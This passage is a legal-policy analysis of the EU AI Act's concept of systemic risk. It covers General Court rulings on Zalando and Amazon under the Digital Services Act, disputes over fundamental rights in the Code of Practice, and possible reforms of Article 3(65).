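On the level reading of Article 3(65), which compares new models with older ones, the engineer and the health researcher would include the risk and the economist might exclude it. They disagree about what to count and whether to include the defenders' response. None of them has made an arithmetic mistake, and more data of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

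Scientific advice can also change after a law has relied on it. Carey describes EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. The rules were clear, but experts later questioned whether they protected the right fish, because catching the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring.

A law can still specify one method before the experts agree. Bank regulators gave each of their five categories equal weight, although economists could defend other weights. For the four specified risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, which is close to the engineer's method. Providers then know what to measure, even if the economist disagrees with the choice of measure.

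The drawback is that developers may neglect risks that are hard to measure. Carey expects them to focus on what they can quantify, and cites the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to a list for "potential consideration". The final Code kept them off the compulsory list.

For risks without an agreed measure, the AI Office could ask providers for results from more than one method. If the results agreed, the provider would have a strong basis for its decision, and if they conflicted, it would at least have to explain why it preferred one of them.

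### What the EU courts have said

The rulings closest to the vagueness objection concern two online shops, Zalando and Amazon. Both challenged the decisions that designated them as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, and both lost in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts.

#### Zalando and the number of users

Zalando sells its own goods and lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an "online platform" under the law. More than 83 million people used the site each month, well above the threshold of 45 million. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of them counted, a figure it calculated from the other sellers' share of sales. According to eucrim's short case summary, *Case T-348/23*, Zalando also claimed that the designation rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

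The General Court rejected all of this on 3 September 2025. Zalando couldn't separate the visitors who had seen other sellers' offers from those who hadn't (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation*, 2025). The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as having seen them.

Zalando complained that the law lacked legal certainty because it didn't explain how to count users. A&L Goodbody reports that the court saw this as flexibility rather than a defect, because services work in different ways. Each company has to choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate how many users it has. It made no difference to the court that the Commission had never adopted the more detailed counting rules that legislators had allowed for, or that the Digital Markets Act gives more guidance on a similar question.

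This reasoning would help the Commission if an AI provider complained that the Act doesn't specify exactly how to count training compute or end-users. It helps less with the definition of systemic risk, because there is no true number at which an impact on the Union market becomes "significant". A website does have a true number of visitors, and a better method gets closer to it even if nobody can count them perfectly.

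#### Amazon and the meaning of "systemic"

*Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, which the General Court decided on 19 November 2025, concerned systemic risk. Amazon relied on its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and equal treatment, but made no separate claim about legal certainty.

Amazon argued that online marketplaces can't cause systemic risks because they don't form a system. Unlike banks, it said, they don't depend on each other, so one can fail without bringing down the next. The General Court replied that the Digital Services Act is meant to reduce risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, so marketplaces don't have to depend on each other to pose such a risk. The court added that Amazon's existing checks didn't rule out the risk, because a marketplace of that size could still expose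 many people to illegal products in future.

The General Court came closest to addressing the vagueness objection when it responded to bevh, a German trade association that supported Amazon. The association complained that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks "remain vague". The court answered that bevh hadn't shown that this lack of precision stopped the rules from helping to protect consumers. That doesn't resolve the objection, because a vague rule can protect consumers and still leave a company unsure what it has to do.

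Part of the judgment could help an AI provider. Amazon had suggested that the EU should select platforms by "qualitative" criteria, such as their effect on society, instead of a fixed number of users. The Commission had considered this before proposing the law but concluded that deciding case by case could cause legal uncertainty, delay and expense. Yet under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission decides case by case, using criteria such as a model's autonomy. The Commission could reply that most leading models exceed the compute threshold anyway, so it rarely needs to designate one.

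Scholars disagree about how much the Amazon ruling clarified. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads it as defining systemic risks under the Digital Services Act as large-scale risks to society and rejecting the comparison with finance. Stanescu, defending his own working paper against Palumbo's criticism, replies in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the court rejected only the idea that the companies must be interconnected. He argues that digital and financial regulation still have much in common, because both give extra duties to a few large firms, try to prevent harm, and leave legislators broad discretion.

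They also disagree about whether the court treated the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks as complete. Stanescu thinks the court left the question open, since it only had to decide whether marketplaces could cause the risks on the list. If he is right, then more than three years after the law was adopted, platforms still don't know for certain whether they must look for other risks.

The ruling would make it harder for an AI provider to argue that "systemic" always implies a network of connected firms. But the court based its answer on the Digital Services Act's own aims and recitals, which concern platforms with many users. It had no reason to consider what "high-impact capabilities" or "value chain" might mean. It also upheld the duties under a lenient proportionality test, asking only whether they were "manifestly inappropriate", so a provider could still argue separately that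 a rule is too unclear.

#### The appeals

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including the claim that the ruling undermined legal certainty. MLex also reports that Amazon has appealed, so the General Court's rulings may not be final.

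The Commission appealed in the Amazon case too, although it had won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Commission objects to how the judges let Amazon challenge the law itself. Under Article 277 TFEU, a company that contests a decision can also argue that the law on which the decision is based is invalid. The Commission had told the General Court that the duties to assess and reduce risks had no direct legal connection with the decision to designate Amazon.

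The outcome matters for AI providers because many never receive such a decision. Their duties begin automatically when a model has high-impact capabilities. A provider that considers Article 55 too vague may have to wait until the Commission rejects its rebuttal, demands information or imposes a fine before it can argue this in court.

### What companies want, and the Commission's answer

Zalando complains on its website that the Digital Services Act gives no clear method for counting users, so some companies have reported visitors and others logged-in customers. After losing in court, it promised to keep campaigning for "clearer, less ambiguous definitions and legal certainty", Courthouse News reported.

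AI companies have made similar complaints. When Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Hugging Face had already objected to requiring companies to address risks that scientists disagreed about. Both were criticizing the Code, which was supposed to make the Act clearer. Companies have an interest in calling rules vague when they would prefer lighter ones, so their complaint is most persuasive when they identify a specific question the text leaves unanswered.

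The Commission has responded mainly with the Code and its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines help a provider estimate its training compute and decide when to notify the Commission, but they don't help much in deciding which dangers are systemic. The 2026 amendment didn't clarify this either, although the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked the Commission for a clear statement.

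The AI Office also prefers to resolve problems in private discussions with providers. A provider may learn from these discussions what the Office expects, but its competitors learn nothing. A formal decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would be more useful to other providers, because the Commission would have to give reasons that a court could review.

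## The objection that the concept is too narrow

Carey finds the AI Act's definition of systemic risk too vague, but also thinks it misses real dangers. These criticisms can both be right, because it is unclear exactly how much more dangerous than older models a leading model must be before a risk counts as systemic, but on the most convincing reading, a risk that is the same in leading and older models doesn't count, however many people it harms.

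Critics call the concept too narrow for four reasons: it covers only the most advanced models, it counts only harm that affects the EU market, the duties apply to models while the harm arises in systems built with them, and the Code of Practice leaves most fundamental rights off its compulsory list.

### Only the most advanced models count

Hacker and colleagues call it a conceptual error to limit systemic risk to the most advanced models. In their view, an older or smaller model also poses a systemic risk if it can cause serious harm that spreads. One of their examples is ageing AI in banks that keeps failing because of "technical debt", the shortcuts and outdated parts that build up in a company's software. They add that the limit would become even harder to apply if progress stalled. If 40 models performed almost equally well, "most advanced" could mean all of them or an arbitrary few.

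Others object to the compute threshold. ALLAI, a Dutch group that took part in drafting the Code, argues in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, could pose systemic risks if fine-tuned to produce manipulative content at scale. Carey makes the same point about a smaller model running inside critical infrastructure.

The Commission could designate such a model, but its provider could still argue, as with the popular but biased chatbot, that the danger isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

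*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a paper by the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects to this double test. It argues that a model past the threshold is already likely to have a large impact, so its provider should also examine familiar dangers that the model's wide use makes worse.

### Harm has to affect the market

Hacker and colleagues also consider the market condition outdated. Discrimination violates people's dignity even if its economic effects are indirect, and a false accusation can ruin someone's reputation without measurably affecting the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the Act, rejected extra conditions more generally. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) quotes her as saying that providers must assess risks to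 rights and democracy without "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria".

The market condition probably excludes few harms in practice. Hacker and colleagues test the definition on discrimination, false statements and environmental damage, and the condition doesn't rule out any of them. They argue, for example, that biased hiring software keeps people out of jobs that suit them and that biased credit scoring cuts off access to capital. The condition matters more in cases like the earlier example of a leak from websites for victims of domestic violence, which would hardly affect trade.

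### The duties stop at the model

Carey's complaint is about the businesses that build systems on a model. Unless a system is high-risk, they mainly have transparency duties, such as marking output as AI-generated.

Carey calls this a regulatory blind spot and warns that companies could exploit it by putting powerful models into products that the law treats as minimal risk. Suppose a company builds a life-advice app on a leading model, and 5 million people use it to decide whether to change jobs or leave their partners. Annex III doesn't list life advice, so the company wouldn't have to look for systemic risks.

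The final Code reduces this blind spot. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online copy by one of the drafters, states that signatories recognise they should consider the systems and software they can reasonably foresee others building their model into. The model's developer should therefore consider advice apps, but it can't examine every app, and the company that knows the users best has no matching duty.

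### The dispute over fundamental rights

The complaint about the Code began with its third draft, in March 2025, which made all but four risks optional. The optional risks included discrimination, sexual images of children, and threats to privacy and freedom of expression. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, published by Tech Policy Press, shows that the list went beyond rights to include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure.

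*EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, gives the drafters' reason. People use general-purpose AI in many ways its developer doesn't directly know about, so the drafters thought the businesses building on a model should answer for those uses.

On 25 March, current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. In the letter, published by Fortune (2025), they warned that providers could adopt "more extreme political positions" and distort European elections. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators and the first to sign, suggested that the political climate may have contributed to the change. Van Sparrentak said that fundamental rights and democracy "are not voluntary".

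The negotiators also argued that they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary. This is useful evidence of their intent, but a court would probably give more weight to the text they adopted than to their later account of it.

In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), groups including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 argued that the draft let providers choose which risks to select instead of requiring them to look for risks. Outside assessors would check only the selected risks, so they might never notice that a provider had left out discrimination. The groups also rejected the drafters' reason for this change, arguing that risks to rights depend partly on how developers train and fine-tune their models.

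CDT also argued from the Act's rules on serious incidents. Providers must report breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and CDT said it would be strange if they never had to assess the danger beforehand. The reporting rule shows that legislators cared about rights at the model level, but because a single case can be a serious incident, it doesn't show that every such breach is systemic.

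#### What the final Code changed

The final Code replaced the optional list with a required search for risks, including those to fundamental rights. ALLAI concluded that the Code no longer treats these risks as secondary. The human-rights group WITNESS, in its comment *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed the Code's "more comprehensive approach to defining systemic risk".

MEPs had mixed feelings about the Code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Benifei said he and a colleague had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he joined Van Sparrentak and others in alleging that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened transparency and risk assessment. In Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and fellow MEP Michael McNamara welcomed the Code as a compromise that offered a "first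 level of protection".

Hacker and colleagues still see a gap, because the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights except under harmful manipulation. They are right that specifying a risk makes a practical difference, since a signatory can drop discrimination after finding that older models discriminate just as much, but it can't drop weapons risks for that reason.

ALLAI also objects that providers decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable. It considers every systemic risk unacceptable. Taken literally, that position would keep almost every leading model off the market, because a provider can make serious harm very unlikely but can rarely make it impossible. It is easier to defend ALLAI's more modest request that providers explain how the public benefits when they release a model despite such a risk.

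### Three harms tested against the definition

Hacker and colleagues test how well each law covers three kinds of harm:

| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered expressly | Covered, though the evidence is mixed |
| False statements by AI ("hallucinations") | Covered on very large platforms | Mostly not covered |
| Environmental damage | Probably covered, through health and other interests | Covered |

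All three count as systemic risks under their own framework, at least when the harm is large enough.

#### Discrimination

Under the AI Act, the main question is whether the most advanced models discriminate more. Hacker and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which larger models trained with feedback showed less of some kinds of explicit bias, such as openly hostile statements. But other research found that *implicit* bias, such as associating a group with less prestigious jobs, seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. One large study found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context.

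A model can improve and become more biased at the same time. CDT cites the example of larger models, which understood African American English better than smaller ones but could also be more prejudiced against it.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Wider use is a weak argument because it comes from a model's reach rather than its capabilities. Greater trust is a stronger argument. If employers stop reviewing rejected applications because the newest model seems competent, its mistakes do more damage, as with the unchecked login pages. The evidence therefore supports counting discrimination as a systemic risk for some models, but a provider would still have to test its own model.

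#### False statements

Hacker and colleagues think hallucinations mostly fall outside the definition because they become less common as models improve. They cite a 2024 study in which the hallucination rate was 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. They leave "a narrow road" for including hallucinations, since a better model's errors may be more convincing and come with sources that look real.

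Despite the trend towards fewer hallucinations, a new model can give more false answers than an older one, because the number depends on how often a model guesses as well as on how many questions it can answer correctly. Suppose an older model answers 300 out of 1,000 questions correctly. It guesses wrongly on 30 percent of the rest and declines to answer the others, so it gives 210 false answers. A newer model answers 600 correctly but guesses wrongly on 60 percent of the rest, which gives 240. Another model that also answers 600 correctly but guesses wrongly on only 10 percent of the rest gives 40.

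A provider could argue that guessing is a propensity, not a capability. But the Commission shouldn't accept the trend alone as a reason to ignore hallucinations. It should ask how often the provider's own model makes false statements and how often people act on them.

#### Environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues include environmental damage because larger models typically use more electricity and water. "Reasoning" models add to this by computing for longer before they answer. To show an effect on the market, Hacker and colleagues cite European Central Bank work on the threat climate change poses to financial stability.

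Hacker and colleagues have a weaker case on the other conditions. A provider could argue that electricity use is a consequence of building and running a capable model, not a danger that comes from its capabilities. They also say little about how the damage spreads across the value chain, and emissions affect people whether or not they use AI.

Environmental damage could qualify as a systemic risk if it comes through the products built on a model, but less clearly than Hacker and colleagues suggest. Suppose a request uses 3 watt-hours with a new model and 0.3 with an old one, and products send a billion requests a day. Switching all of them to the new model would raise daily consumption from 0.3 to 3 gigawatt-hours, and the extra demand would come through the value chain.

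### Sexualised deepfakes

Ordinary image models can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Hacker and colleagues use this as evidence that models far from the frontier can cause serious and widespread harm. If such images are no easier to produce with a leading model than with an old one, and no more harmful, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities.

The issue became urgent when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated sexualised images of women and girls. Agence Europe's *54 MEPs call for European social media as an alternative to X* reports that MEPs from five political groups wrote in January 2026 to the Commission's president about the dangers of X.

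The EU responded by banning AI nudification apps instead of widening the definition of systemic risk. The Digital Omnibus added the ban to the AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. To enforce it, a regulator doesn't have to show that the model is advanced or that the images affect the market.

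The ban shows that a harm can fall outside the concept of systemic risk and still be illegal. But it came after many people had suffered the harm, whereas a duty to assess risks is supposed to find dangers early. The ban also applies to AI systems rather than models, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes an image model for others to download.

### A protein model that may not be "general-purpose"

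The ESM3 protein-design models may fall outside the rules because they aren't clearly general-purpose. Extending the rules to less advanced models wouldn't change that.

Qureshi and colleagues find support for both sides in the Act. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data using self-supervision, should count as general. The smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. But the typical examples in Recital 99 are models that produce text, audio, images or video, and ESM3 produces none of these.

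ESM3 can design new proteins, predict a protein's shape and suggest what it does. The Act doesn't specify whether different tasks within one science are enough to make a model general.

The Commission's guidelines would probably exclude this biological model. They treat language as special because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they exclude models built only to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues warn that the same reasoning could exclude other biological models, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

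The Commission could revise its guidelines without a new law. A rule that counted every large scientific model as general-purpose would also cover harmless weather models, but a narrower rule could include models that work with biological sequences, which Annex XIII already mentions. A court might still decide that such models aren't "general-purpose".

### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law doesn't have to cover every risk. Hacker and colleagues agree, and object only to limiting the Act's coverage through the definition of systemic risk. The definition matters in practice because it determines which risks the largest providers have to assess.

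#### Do other laws fill the gap?

CDT examined the other rules on which the Code's drafters had relied and found gaps in each:

| Rules | Main gap |
|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Many products aren't high-risk, and their makers often can't change the model inside |
| Data protection law | Whether it covers a model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous |
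| Digital Services Act | The duty to assess risks to rights applies only to very large platforms and search engines |
| Digital Markets Act | It covers only designated companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights |

The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules, which makes the gap in them more serious. The Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but Uuk reports that this duty applies only from 2 December 2027. In November 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for these assessments.

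Other laws provide some protection. An employer that rejects people because of their ethnicity already breaks EU equality law, whichever software it uses. But each victim has to discover and prove the discrimination. A model provider could find the same bias before thousands of employers start using the model.

#### Would a longer list weaken the most important tests?

In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

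A longer compulsory list could leave less time to test for the gravest dangers. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days to test a model for most systemic risks. A company with four testing teams could cover four risks in that time, but 12 risks would take 60 business days, or about three months. If a rival were about to release a model, the company might shorten every test, including those for biological weapons.

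The largest developers could avoid dividing their staff's attention by hiring more people. Testing for discrimination also requires different expertise from testing whether a model can help someone make a virus, so the same specialists wouldn't have to do both. The AI Office can't expand as easily, and its staff would have to read all the additional results. The argument about attention is therefore stronger for the regulator than for the companies.

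### What each reform would cost

Changing Article 3(65) would take a new EU law, and legislators left the definition alone in 2026, so a quick reform looks unlikely.

#### Separating the risk from the choice of provider

Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk without referring to the most advanced models and let a separate rule decide which providers have the extra duties. Under that rule, a small developer could be exempt even if its model posed a systemic risk.

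The change would affect the companion chatbot described earlier, which makes 8 percent of its users seriously dependent. Under the present definition, its developer may disregard this risk if an older model does the same. Under the proposal, the developer would have to deal with it. The developer would also no longer have to choose an older model for comparison, which would remove one of the main causes of uncertainty.

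Broadening the concept would remove an important limit. Almost any serious fault in a widely used model could then count as a systemic risk. To keep the concept from becoming vague, legislators would need to define more clearly how severe or widespread the harm must be.

Part of the present limit is also worth keeping. If 50 older models can already help a fraudster write convincing emails, blocking such requests on the newest model won't prevent much fraud, because the fraudster can use another model. By contrast, a less biased model helps the people it affects even if every other model remains biased. Legislators could therefore keep the comparison with older models for deliberate misuse and drop it for harm that a model causes in ordinary use. This would have fewer drawbacks than removing the comparison altogether.

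#### Dropping the market condition

Hacker and colleagues would also delete the requirement of an impact on the Union market. This would change relatively little, since the condition excludes few large harms. It probably wouldn't undermine the AI Act's legal basis either, as the Digital Services Act shows. Legislators could instead require an impact "in the Union", so that providers wouldn't have to assess harm that occurs only elsewhere.

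Until then, Hacker and colleagues want guidelines or a new recital stating that an impact on the market includes harm to fundamental rights. The Commission could issue guidelines fairly quickly, but a court could reject them. A new recital would carry more weight, but it would have to come with a new law.

#### Adding rights to the Code

Adding discrimination to the Code's compulsory list wouldn't require legislation. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first one in mid-2027. But a signatory could still argue that discrimination by its model isn't systemic under the Act.

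The Code's method would also have to change, because the capability tiers it requires for specified risks don't suit discrimination. Otherwise, companies might measure a model's capabilities without finding out whom it treats unfairly.

#### Extending the duties to systems

Legislators could close the blind spot by giving more duties to businesses that build on or fine-tune models. Carey warns that this could overburden small companies and divide responsibility among too many people. If each of the 5,000 firms in the login example spent 50 hours looking for systemic risks, the total would be 250,000 hours. Much of that work would repeat the same tests, and most of the firms couldn't change the model.

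Making model providers share more of what they already know would be cheaper. CDT complained that the third draft required providers to document their checks for bias but not to share that documentation with the businesses using their models. A recruitment firm that received the results could test the weak points in its own product, but the provider might have to reveal information it would rather keep from competitors.
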